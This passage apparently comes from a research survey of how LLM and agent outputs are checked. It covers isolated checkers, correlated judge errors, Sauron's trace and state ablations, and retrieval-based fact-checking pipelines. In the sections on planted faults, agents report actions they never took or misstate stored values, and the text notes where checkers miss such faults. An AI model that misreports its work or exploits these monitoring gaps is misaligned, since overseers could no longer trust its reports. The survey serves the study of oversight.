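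MirageCheck uses one model and one image throughout, so its gain comes entirely from dividing up the work and controlling what each call sees. However, the procedure rejects more than a third of the right answers. In repeated revision, it mainly prevented accuracy from falling. When the model revised its answers over five rounds with its own direct verdicts as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck's verdicts, it was 41.3%.

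### Training with an isolated checker

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses isolation during training. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays three roles under different prompts. The Solver reads a question and a set of retrieved documents and writes an answer. The Proposer sees only that answer and breaks it into short questions, each paired with a claimed answer. If the Solver writes that a contract allows returns within 30 days, the Proposer might ask "How many days does the contract allow for returns?" and give the claimed answer "30". The Checker receives this question and the documents, but not the Solver's text or the "30". It answers several times, and its most common answer is used.

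Software then compares the Checker's answers with the claims. The reward is 0 if every claim matches and −1 otherwise, no matter how many claims fail to match. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses this reward to train the model on both the Solver's and the Checker's output. People don't have to supply correct answers for the training.

The trained model's answers agreed with their source documents much more often. Its average score on two collections of tests, RAGTruth and FaithBench, rose from 55.2% to about 75%. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a single long document supports an answer, the score rose from 57.1% to as much as 85.2%.

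Li and colleagues also tested how much training on the Checker's output helped beyond training on the Solver's alone. The untrained model averaged 19.3% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Training on biomedical questions raised this to 29.2% with only the Solver's output and to 35.7% with both. With general questions as training data, adding the Checker's output still helped on the multi-document questions, but it hardly changed the RAGTruth scores and lowered the FACTS Grounding score from 80.1% to 76.6%.

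These comparisons do not isolate the effect of hiding the answer, because no version of the system let the Checker see the Solver's text. A Checker that could see it might have produced much the same reward. The reward also measures agreement between two roles of the same model, so a wrong claim earns the full reward if both roles misread a document in the same way.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

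If copies of one model share errors, the obvious alternative is to combine models from different developers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They gave 18 models a research report or a coding agent's trace, together with one requirement, and asked whether the work met it. Human annotators had labelled all 2,458 cases. The errors of three leading judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding.

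The judges also erred in different directions. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. Asking one judge repeatedly helped less. Nearly all of the gain came within three to five votes, because further votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

An overlap of 16% is well above the 4% or so that independent errors would produce at the judges' error rates of roughly 7%. If two judges each get 100 cases wrong and share 28 of them, they get 172 different cases wrong together, and 28 of 172 is about 16%. An overlap of 16% therefore means that the second judge repeats about 28% of the first judge's errors. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since the two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the cases.

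*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, one model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The correlation was stronger for more accurate models, so combining models may become less useful as they improve.

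The results from Peng and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues can both hold, because the two groups measured different things. Peng and colleagues measured how often two judges are wrong on the same case. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched. In the example above, the two judges could give the same wrong answer on all 28 cases that both get wrong. Holding back outputs when the judges disagree would then catch the first judge's other 72 errors, but those 28 would pass with both judges' approval.

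Even when models disagree and some are right, a majority vote can discard the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that answered correctly.

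Disagreement can still be a useful warning. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran a first model's answer through a second model and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. They scored this signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the ability gap between the two models made no clear difference on MMLU, which suggests that the benefit came from the models having learned different things. On a trivia test, the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal for some pairings. All the models in the study were small.

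### Separate agents at equal compute

A pipeline with two agents usually uses more computing time than a single agent, so a fair test has to give both the same amount. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, does this for questions that require several linked facts. The designs it tests include debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own.

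*PACE* (2026) summarises the results by reasoning budget. At 100 tokens (word fragments), debate led the single agent by 7.7 percentage points, but the budget was so small that the reasoning broke off early in both designs. The single agent led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. These are the budgets the researchers requested. They could not reliably measure how many tokens the models actually used, which weakens the comparison.

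*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite result against a different baseline, a single model that answered repeatedly and took its most common answer. That baseline reached at most 68.7% accuracy. Debate reached 70.0% within a comparable budget, and a mixture of five models that built on one another's answers reached 71.4%. The mixture's lead may come partly from knowledge that one model alone lacks. Debates and mixtures also produce answers rather than accept or reject them, so neither comparison directly measures what a checker adds. The results suggest that, with equal compute, using several agents instead of one changes accuracy by a few points in either direction.

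### The errors these experiments leave out

Separating the roles therefore seems to bring a modest improvement, mostly where the available material is enough to expose the error. A checker from another developer is likely to do better than a copy of the executor, and the way the checking task is set up can matter as much as which model does it. These experiments can't show what happens when the material is insufficient, because a capable model could in principle find the answer to each test question in the image, the documents or its own training. A high detection rate on mathematics or medical images would not transfer to an accounts agent that takes a wrong amount from an email, because the material it has does not expose the error.

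Jin and colleagues did run one small experiment that supplied evidence. Five models judged proposed answers to questions about whether a marked region in a medical image lay to the left or right of the middle, or above or below it. With the image alone, the models returned a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. Adding a true but irrelevant coordinate, such as the region's height for a left-or-right question, gave 44%, and adding the coordinate that settled the question gave 57%. Only the relevant coordinate helped, and even with it these small models failed to return a correct verdict in 43% of attempts.

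## Experiments that change what the checker can look up

Jin and colleagues added a coordinate to an image question, changing the evidence but not the checking model. Other researchers have done the same with execution logs, databases and web pages. The most useful of these experiments also keep the checker's instructions fixed, so that a change in the error rate can be attributed to the evidence.

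In an early experiment from 2023, Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with and without its search tool and found that the tool accounted for most of the gain on question answering. The same model wrote, criticised and revised the answers, so the comparison can't show how much of that gain came from finding errors and how much from knowing how to correct them. Later studies mostly score the checker's verdicts directly.

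### How Sauron checks a finished run

Sanayei and colleagues, at Scale AI and the University of Arizona, ran the most detailed study of this kind on their own verifier, Sauron. Sauron grades a finished agent run against a list of written criteria and marks each met or unmet. For the budgeting assistant, one criterion concerned the savings goal and another concerned the bank lookup.

A small model first groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence. Each group goes to an investigator, a model that can search the state and the trace. Each query returns a limited excerpt, never the full state or trace. For example, the investigator might search for account lookups and then ask for the balance that one of them returned.

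The evidence verifier checks each claim the investigator submits against the address it cites. It uses exact comparison, or an isolated model call when the claim needs reading. (MARCH isolates its Checker more strictly by also hiding the claimed answer.) Rejected claims go back to the investigator with a reason.

Once the investigator proposes a verdict, a component called the finalizer decides whether to accept it. It requires at least one verified claim and checks that the cited claims are relevant and support the verdict. For example, if a criterion covers every subscription, evidence about three of them isn't enough to mark the criterion as met. The receipt then stores the verdict, the reasoning, and the verified claims.

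The main test used 100 runs in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests such as auditing a user's subscriptions. The median run had 53 logged events and 20 tool calls. Two people independently graded 2,586 criteria with access to all the evidence. They agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet.

Sanayei and colleagues measured F1 with "unmet" as the positive class. Sauron scored 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the checking model. It passed 21 criteria that the annotators had failed, about 1.2% of all the criteria it passed, and failed 44 that they had passed.

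The researchers reviewed all 65 disagreements and attributed all but three to how the criterion should be read. In one case, the criterion included the year of a billing date, and Sauron failed a report that gave only "May 22". Missing evidence seems to have caused few of the errors that remained when both the state and the trace were available, although the developers were judging their own system.

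### Taking the trace away from one checker

Sanayei and colleagues disabled or replaced parts of Sauron one at a time, on a smaller set of 860 decisions, to find out which ones mattered. They used the same checking model throughout.

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace placed in the investigator's prompt | +0.01 | 3.03 |
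| No testing of claims against their sources | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| No model call to read passages, exact comparisons kept | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No exact comparisons, all claims sent to the model call | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Removing the trace, and with it the evidence, lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the tests on claims, which take a second look at that evidence, lowered F1 by a fifth as much, and that loss came entirely from claims that need reading.

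The size of the gap depends on the cases in the set, which combined 506 criteria from ordinary runs with 354 cases from a suite of planted faults and clean controls. Many of those faults are visible only in the trace. In the main test, only 16% of the criteria concerned the agent's process, so the loss on an ordinary mix of criteria would probably be smaller than 0.15.

The figure of 0.03 also doesn't cover the whole checking process. Even without the tests, the investigator had to give an address where the software could find something, and the finalizer still reviewed each verdict. None of these variants removed the state but kept the trace, so the experiment gives no comparable figure for the effect of access to the state.

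### Why scores for whole systems are hard to interpret

The main test also included four checkers from other developers. All five systems used GPT-5.6 Sol and graded the same runs.

| System | Evidence besides the final answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | State, before and after | 0.92 |
| Sauron | State and trace | 0.96 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 |

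In all but the last row of the table, scores rise by 0.27 with access to the state and by another 0.04 with the trace. But Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both and scored lower than the system that read only the answer. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for code-generation tasks, while Gandalf chooses what to inspect as it goes. The systems differ in their instructions, tools and procedures, and any of these could account for part of the gaps.

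A breakdown by type of criterion better indicates why Sauron led Gandalf. Averaged over eight checking models, Sauron's lead was 0.07 on criteria about the agent's process and 0.01 on criteria about the outcome. Gandalf couldn't see the trace, which should put it at a disadvantage mainly on process criteria, so access to the trace probably explains most of the lead.

Sanayei and colleagues also built the winning system, Sauron, and chose its evidence types and search limits using 50 other runs from the same internal collection, whereas the rival systems mostly ran with their released settings. An independent test on unfamiliar tasks might well find a smaller lead.

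Gandalf still scored 0.90 on process criteria with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some actions leave traces in the state, and an agent's closing message is often a fair account of what it did, though the message helps only if it is accurate.

### Rival checkers with the full trace

The researchers planted faults in recorded runs. They made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean control, covering 13 types of fault. One type removes a successful tool call from the trace. Another adds a claim about an action the agent never took, and a third changes a stored value but not the agent's report of it.

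The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (d − f), averaged over the 13 types. Sauron scored 0.95. In their usual form, Gandalf scored 0.09 and Autorubric scored −0.17.

The researchers then gave these two systems the full trace as text. Gandalf rose to 0.67 and Autorubric to 0.71. Because the model and the standard instructions were unchanged, these large gains are some of the clearest evidence in the study that access matters. Both systems still finished at least 0.24 behind Sauron, so Sanayei and colleagues conclude that access alone is not enough.

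For Autorubric, that conclusion doesn't really follow. It received the trace but could not inspect the state, and two types of fault, a changed stored value and a write that silently failed, can be found only in the state. Its scores on these two were −0.94 and −0.20. Its mean on the other 11 types, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.94, compared with 0.95 for Sauron. So nearly all of its deficit comes from the two types of fault it lacked the evidence to detect.

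A checker that receives the same material for both members of a pair should score about zero, so a score of −0.94 looks odd. The scoring rule probably explains it. An abstention counts as a missed fault on the faulty run and as a false alarm on the clean one, so a checker that always abstained would score −1.

Gandalf is a better example of failing despite having access. It had the trace and could also query the state, yet it scored −0.27 and −0.10 on the same two types and averaged about 0.83 on the other 11. Missing verdicts may explain part of the negative scores here too. A long trace in the prompt can't be the whole problem, because Sauron did just as well when it received the trace that way.

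Sauron's instructions tell the investigator to compare what the agent reported with what the state contains, and one of its claim types is for recording discrepancies. That may be what Gandalf lacked. Testing this would require giving Gandalf the same instructions, but in this experiment it kept its own.

More structure didn't always help. When the planted fault was a tool call moved to after the final reply, Sauron scored 0.69, while Autorubric with the full trace scored 1.00.

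The researchers also tested the checkers on TRAIL, a collection of real agent errors that includes traces but no state. Every checker had the same evidence, but their results still differed. On the larger part of the collection, Sauron found 73% of the places where annotators had marked an error, compared with 53% for Gandalf and 55% for the collection's own judge. Sauron also cost about twice as much to run as either, so some of the gain may come from more computing.

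### Hiding part of the record and putting it back

In practice, a checker may have only part of the trace. One tool call can bundle several operations, a second agent can return a result without showing how it got there, and software can drop old messages to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, imitated these three situations with about 2,200 recorded cases from four benchmarks. They showed a checker the full trace, then the same trace with part hidden, and then the trace with the hidden part restored. Seven models served as checkers, each using four checking procedures.

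The main measure is the transport failure rate, which is the share of judgements correct with the full record that became wrong or disappeared when part of the record was hidden. The rate was 31.0% for bundled operations, 30.9% for work handed to another agent and 20.3% for dropped history. Restoring the record recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived.

The measure leaves out judgements that were wrong at first, some of which may have become right, so a rate of 31% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 31 points.

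The checking procedure affected how the checkers failed. With bundled operations, checkers that judged the record directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases they had previously got right and no verdict in 0.7%. Checkers that first had to cite evidence and decide whether it was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% of such cases and no verdict in 24.0%. The second procedure's transport failure rate is about twice as high, but it could be safer in a pipeline where the gate holds unresolved cases for a person.

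Letting the checker request more of the record didn't solve the problem either. Checkers with this option still lost 25.0% of their correct judgements when operations were bundled.

Sheshanarayana and Goli also varied how much evidence they hid, using two models on two of the benchmarks. They selected a stretch of each run and hid about 25%, 50% or 75% of the evidence in it. Depending on the model and benchmark, the transport failure rate was between 16.9% and 24.3% when they hid 25%, and between 21.1% and 31.4% when they hid 75%. Hiding three times as much evidence added only 3 to 8 percentage points.

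The same four combinations showed what it took to recover a lost judgement.

| What the checker received after a failure | Lost judgements recovered |
|---|---|
| The same reduced record again | 23% to 33% |
| The names and order of the hidden actions and tools | 34% to 54% |
| The exact hidden evidence | 74% to 83% |

In the top row, which serves as a control, the researchers just asked the checker again, and between a quarter and a third of the lost judgements came back. Those losses therefore reflect the checker's inconsistency rather than missing evidence. Most of the other losses did depend on the evidence, particularly its content. A log that lists which tools ran but omits what they returned gives the checker much less evidence.

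### Letting the checker inspect the result itself

A trace records only what the executor looked at, so a checker that relies on it may miss whatever the executor missed. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared reading the trace with making a fresh inspection. In their pipeline, an executor makes several attempts at a task, and an evaluator picks the best one and supplies findings for improving both agents' instructions. The evaluator can open files and query the environment in the full version, but can only read the existing traces in the reduced version.

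With the same model in both versions, removing fresh inspection lowered the success rate from 37.0% to 34.3% on 600 office-automation tasks and from 49.5% to 46.0% on 97 banking tasks. On 133 professional documents, the average quality score fell from 82.4% to 80.5%. Each figure is a mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.2 points, so no single difference is very reliable, although performance fell in all three tests.

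These losses look small compared with the trace's effect on Sauron, but Lin and colleagues measured the quality of the final output, not the accuracy of the verdicts. When every attempt is wrong, an evaluator that rejects them all is accurate but doesn't raise the success rate. A fresh look can also mislead the evaluator. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output.

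### Removing evidence from outside the material

The state and the trace both come from the executor's own run, and an outside source can settle questions that neither covers. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) measured how much an outside source adds when the material under review is a short video. For instance, a clip may show a real flood while its caption names the wrong city and year. A news report could reveal the error even if nothing in the footage does.

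The benchmark has 195 videos, each with a written claim that annotators labelled as supported, refuted or insufficient. The evidence consists of speech transcripts, web search results and descriptions of video frames. Claude Sonnet 4 adds one item at a time until it judges the evidence sufficient, then discards items it doesn't need and gives a verdict. The measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

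Removing the web results lowered macro-F1 by 0.196 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.28), from 0.469 to 0.273. Removing only the frames and transcripts left it almost unchanged, at 0.484. Without web results, the checker used 7.3 items of evidence per video instead of 4.1, but the extra material from the video did not make up for the missing web results.

Much of the loss came from the model abstaining. Without web results, it answered "insufficient" for 153 of the 195 videos, although only 59 carried that label. It found 134 of the claims consistent with the video but usually didn't treat this as proof that they were true.

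The annotators had used web evidence when they assigned the labels, which may favour a checker that sees similar pages. Even with nearly all of that evidence available, macro-F1 reached only 0.518, possibly because Chen and colleagues cut every item to its first 150 characters.

### Telling the author of a check what evidence will exist

In some pipelines, the checker is a program that a model must write before there is any output to check. *Veritas* adds three things to the model's instructions. An evidence description lists what the program will receive when it runs. A library of 19,603 domain rules supplies requirements that the task doesn't state, for example that an agent must get confirmation before it issues a refund. Nine principles for writing the program include accepting correct work that takes an unexpected form.

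These additions change what the check's author knows, not what the finished program can look up. They are relevant here because a check can use only the evidence its author planned for.

The researchers compared the programs' verdicts with official ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They counted every missing verdict as a disagreement. GLM-5.2 wrote all the programs. The two benchmarks were τ²-bench (customer-service conversations) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

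| Version | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Without the evidence description | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Without the domain rules | 0.472 | 0.741 (rules never used) |
| Without the writing principles | 0.250 | 0.709 |
| None of the three | 0.563 | 0.678 |

On τ²-bench, adding the domain rules made a large difference, because the agent has to follow policies in conversation that the task doesn't state. But adding the rules and the evidence description without the writing principles gave a worse result than adding nothing. The model wrote more checks, and these rejected more correct work.

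On the software repairs, the evidence description mainly affected whether a program returned a verdict. Removing it raised the number of missing verdicts from 15 to 46 out of 435, while agreement on the cases with a verdict fell only from 0.807 to 0.779.

The harness mattered at least as much as any of the three additions. Seven ordinary harnesses, all running GLM-5.2 without the additions, scored from 0.164 to 0.726 on τ²-bench and from 0.396 to 0.693 on SWE-bench Verified.

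Small differences in these figures mean little. Two runs of the full system on SWE-bench Verified scored 0.720 and 0.741, so the 0.032 drop from removing the writing principles may be partly chance. The τ²-bench results probably overstate the benefit of the domain rules, because the airline and banking rules came from the benchmark's own material and the researchers designed the additions using the same tasks on which they report results.

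### The losses side by side

The losses in this table use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable across studies.

| Study | What the researchers removed or hid | Loss | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues (CRITIC) | Search tool | Most of the gain on question answering | Yes |
| Sanayei and colleagues, Sauron | Trace | 0.15 F1 | Yes |
| Sanayei and colleagues, Sauron | Testing of claims against sources | 0.03 F1 | Yes |
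| Sanayei and colleagues, Gandalf on planted faults | Trace | d − f from 0.67 to 0.09 | Yes |
| Sanayei and colleagues, Autorubric on planted faults | Trace | d − f from 0.71 to −0.17 | Yes |
| Sanayei and colleagues, Sauron against Autorubric | State and trace | F1 from 0.96 to 0.65 | Yes, but the systems differed |
| Sheshanarayana and Goli | 25% to 75% of the evidence in part of a run | 17% to 31% of correct judgements | Yes |
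| Lin and colleagues | Fresh inspection by the evaluator | 1.9 to 3.5 points of output quality or success | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Web search results | 0.196 macro-F1 | Yes |
| *Veritas*, τ²-bench | Domain rules | 0.315 kappa | Yes, the model that writes the checks |
| *Veritas*, SWE-bench Verified | Evidence description | 0.162 kappa | Yes, the model that writes the checks |

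## Tests of document collections and vector databases

Several losses in the table above came from removing text that the checker could search. A text search has several steps that can each fail separately, so a checker can miss an error even when the collection contains the right document.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The check starts by splitting the text into claims. *CAAFC* (2026), a fact-checking system that takes dates into account, prompts a model for sub-claims that each cover one concept and make sense without the original sentence. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written news answers, has a model list everything that might be verifiable and then filters the list.

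"The contract allows returns within 30 days" concerns one concept but doesn't identify the contract. A checkable version would be "The contract now in force with this supplier lets the firm return goods up to 30 days after delivery." If the splitter drops the supplier or the date, the search can't use them.

An embedding model then turns the claim into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same model has already done this for every passage in the collection, and a vector database stores the results. The software compares the claim's vector a with each passage's vector b:

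cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, vectors usually have hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two, and the claim's vector is (3, 4).

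| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's contract: "The buyer may return goods within 30 days of delivery." | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Current contract: "Goods may go back no later than 14 days after receipt." | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| Current contract: "The supplier ships within 30 days of the order." | (5, 0) | 0.60 |

The software ranks the passages and keeps the top k, where the designer chooses k. A model then marks each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. These three categories match FEVER's labels for whole claims, which *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes as the standard scheme.

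With k = 1, the checker receives only last year's clause. It reads the clause correctly, marks the claim as verified and files a receipt with an accurate quotation from a real contract, although the current return period is 14 days. With k = 3, it also receives one clause that contradicts the claim and one that doesn't address it. It then needs the contracts' dates to choose between the two conflicting clauses.

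The cosine score can't show whether a text supports or refutes a claim, because it measures closeness of wording and topic. Rahman and colleagues note that factually incorrect content can score high on similarity measures in general. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of how unreliable news stories spread, therefore used a similarity threshold of 0.60 to find fact-checks that might concern an article, and a separate classifier to decide whether they refuted it.

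### Four ways to miss the 14-day clause

| Failure | What happened | Part responsible | A test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody added the current contract | The collection | Look for the document by hand |
| Not retrieved | The 14-day clause ranked below the cut-off | The splitter, the embedding model or the choice of k | Reword the claim or raise k |
| Misread | The checker received the clause and marked it as silent | The checking model | Give the same clause to another reader |
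| Out of date | The old contract had no mark to show that it had lapsed | The upkeep of the collection | Compare its dates with the firm's list of contracts |

An error can come from more than one part of the system. In the example with k = 1, the old contract was unmarked and the search left out the new one. Either a date filter or a larger k would have exposed the error.

The earlier formula for the detection rate needs one more factor when the checker has to search. Let h be the share of covered cases in which the search returns the relevant passage:

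d = c·h·r·m + (1 − c·h)·d₀

A passage missing from the collection lowers c, one the search fails to find lowers h, an outdated one lowers r, and a misread one lowers m. In the earlier starting case, d was 0.82 with perfect retrieval. If the search finds only three quarters of the relevant passages, while the documents and checking model stay the same, d falls to 0.69 and the residual error rises from 2.1% to 3.5%.

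### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore (2023) used claim splitting to grade long answers. It measures factual precision, the share of a text's individual facts that a chosen source supports. Leaving out a fact therefore doesn't lower an answer's score, and the same answer can score differently when checked against a different source.

SAFE (2024), the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator from Google DeepMind and Stanford, also splits long answers into pieces, but it compares them with Google search results. BTW Media's *Google and Stanford researchers launch AI fact-checking tool* gives SAFE's accuracy as 76%, but that figure is for contested facts, so it doesn't measure SAFE's accuracy on ordinary claims.

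### Trusted sources first, then the open web

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that searches specialist archives, such as medical or legal databases, before the open web. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first answers from memory. If the answer meets the conditions in the question and a critic's confidence score is high enough, the pipeline releases it without a search.

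Otherwise, the pipeline searches the trusted sources and a grader discards irrelevant passages. The model writes a new answer from the remaining passages, splits it into claims and scores each claim against them. If the score is too low, the pipeline searches the open web. If that fails too, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

The baseline was the same Llama model answering from memory. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the two answers to each question and could call a tie.

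| Benchmark | Questions compared | Pipeline preferred | Baseline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA (who held a post between two dates) | 86 | 83.7% | 4.7% |
| MMLU Global Facts (world statistics) | 50 | 78.0% | 6.0% |
| FreshQA (current events, many false premises) | 150 | 64.7% | 10.7% |
| TruthfulQA (popular myths) | 150 | 54.7% | 8.0% |
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 150 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

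The pipeline's lead was largest on narrow facts that a small model is unlikely to have memorised. The TimeQA result covers only 86 of the 150 planned questions because the researchers ran out of search quota. The design focuses on specialist fields, but all five benchmarks test general knowledge, and Haque and colleagues did not compare the trusted sources with the open web. The results therefore don't show whether searching the trusted sources first helps.

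They also don't isolate the effect of the checking step. The baseline had no search, second draft or claim check, so much of the gain may have come from letting the executor read web pages before it answered. Testing a version with search but no final claim check would have separated the two effects.

After the check, the retrieved passages still did not support 33.1% of the claims in the final answers on MMLU Global Facts and 13.6% on TimeQA. Haque and colleagues attribute the MMLU Global Facts figure mostly to small differences in units or dates, which have a large effect on the percentage when an answer contains only two or three claims.

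The researchers sorted the 65 comparisons that the pipeline lost into six overlapping types. In about 30, the baseline already answered well enough from memory. In about 14, the pipeline accepted a false premise. For example, when asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, it found accurate reports of his 2022 win and wrongly treated them as confirmation of a second.

In about 12 of the pipeline's losses to the baseline, it gave a long, hedged denial where the judge preferred a plain "no". Irrelevant material in a retrieved passage misled the model in about nine, a source used a different year or unit in about five, and the model misread a table in about four. These counts aren't error rates, because they leave out questions that the pipeline got wrong but the baseline answered no better.

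### A knowledge graph backed by web search

In *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) removed parts of their system one at a time. Their checker starts with Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as linked triplets, such as (Canberra, capital of, Australia). It looks up the people and places in a claim, follows links to related facts and discards those that seem irrelevant.

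An agent based on GPT-4o then decides whether to give a verdict, follow more links or search the web. The system converts useful web sentences into triplets and adds them to the graph, but treats them as less reliable than Wikidata's facts. The researchers tuned the agent's prompts on 150 practice claims.

The evaluation used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on refuted ones, so guessing scores 50%. Across seven datasets, the system averaged 74.3%, compared with 68.9% for FIRE, an earlier checker that alternates between searching and reasoning, and 64.4% for GPT-4o without retrieval. On FEVER, GPT-4o alone scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing, while the full system, built on the same model, scored 91.9%.

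The last column below is calculated from the published scores on FEVER, HOVER (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), LIAR-New (claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact) and AVeriTeC (claims with evidence from the web).

| Version | FEVER | AVeriTeC | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| Web only | 79.6% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Graph and web, without the agent | 85.4% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
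| Graph and tuned agent, without the web | 76.5% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| Graph, web and untuned agent | 89.1% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| Full system | 91.9% | 73.2% | 76.4% |

Removing the web from the full system lowered the average score by 7.7 points, and removing the agent lowered it by 3.8. Access to web pages therefore mattered about twice as much as the agent's control of the search, which Gong and colleagues emphasise. Adding the graph to a plain web search raised the average score by less than a point and lowered the AVeriTeC score. Gong and colleagues did not test the agent with the web but without the graph, so the graph's contribution to the full system is unknown.

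The size of the overall lead over FIRE is also uncertain. The main results give the full system 72.8% on HOVER and 81.3% on LIAR-New, but the table showing the effect of removing components gives it 69.8% and 70.8%. With the lower figures, the overall lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 3.5, and FIRE scores higher on LIAR-New.

LIAR-New has a further difficulty, because a web search for a PolitiFact claim may find PolitiFact's own article about it, which gives away the answer. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) pointed out this problem with unrestricted searches and used only evidence that predates the claim. A checker that copies a published verdict may be useful, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

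On FEVER, the agent had stopped after its first look at the graph in 64.8% of the wrong verdicts. On the four other datasets analysed, it had judged the graph insufficient and asked for a web search in 75% to 98% of the failures. This suggests that facts were missing from the graph, although the agent may sometimes have overlooked facts that were there.

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) provides more evidence that access to sources can make up for a smaller model. Its checker used a 4-billion-parameter model with live web search and reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, ahead of earlier systems built on GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. According to the paper, earlier systems used fixed document stores, so a difference in evidence may explain part of the result. A live search may also find published verdicts.

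### Claims less than a day old

News from the past few hours is a harder test, because a model can't have learned it in training and fact-checkers have rarely published a verdict on it. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested RealTiCheck, a tool from the University of California San Diego, on claims about such news in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. However, *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* reports that models score well on claims from fact-checking websites even when the claims are newer than the models' training data, so a recent claim isn't always a hard one.

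RealTiCheck uses ordinary web search instead of a vector database. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, a model writes five questions that challenge a claim, and the tool takes the top ten results for each question from news outlets the user chooses. It breaks the results into pieces, judges each piece and combines the judgements into a verdict of supported or not supported.

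On existing benchmarks, the tool reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Using only relevant documents improved macro-F1 by 14.7% over unfiltered search results, more than the 5.9% gain from using only mainstream news. Using both filters improved it by 19.1%. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also reports a benefit from selected evidence, in a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims.

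For the study of fresh claims, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old over six days. The researchers then compared the tool's verdicts with the fact-checkers'.

The results depended on how much of the evidence had to favour a claim before the tool marked it as supported. With a threshold of 75%, the precision for supported claims was 0.88. If a pipeline released only supported claims, about 12% of them would be wrong, taking the fact-checkers' verdicts as correct. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. On the benchmarks, a majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a well-chosen threshold.

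On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the tool's F1 score for supported claims was 0.87. Homeland Security News Wire writes that the tool agreed with the fact-checkers 87% of the time, probably because it misread this figure. F1 is not an agreement rate, and the unanimous claims were presumably easier than the rest.

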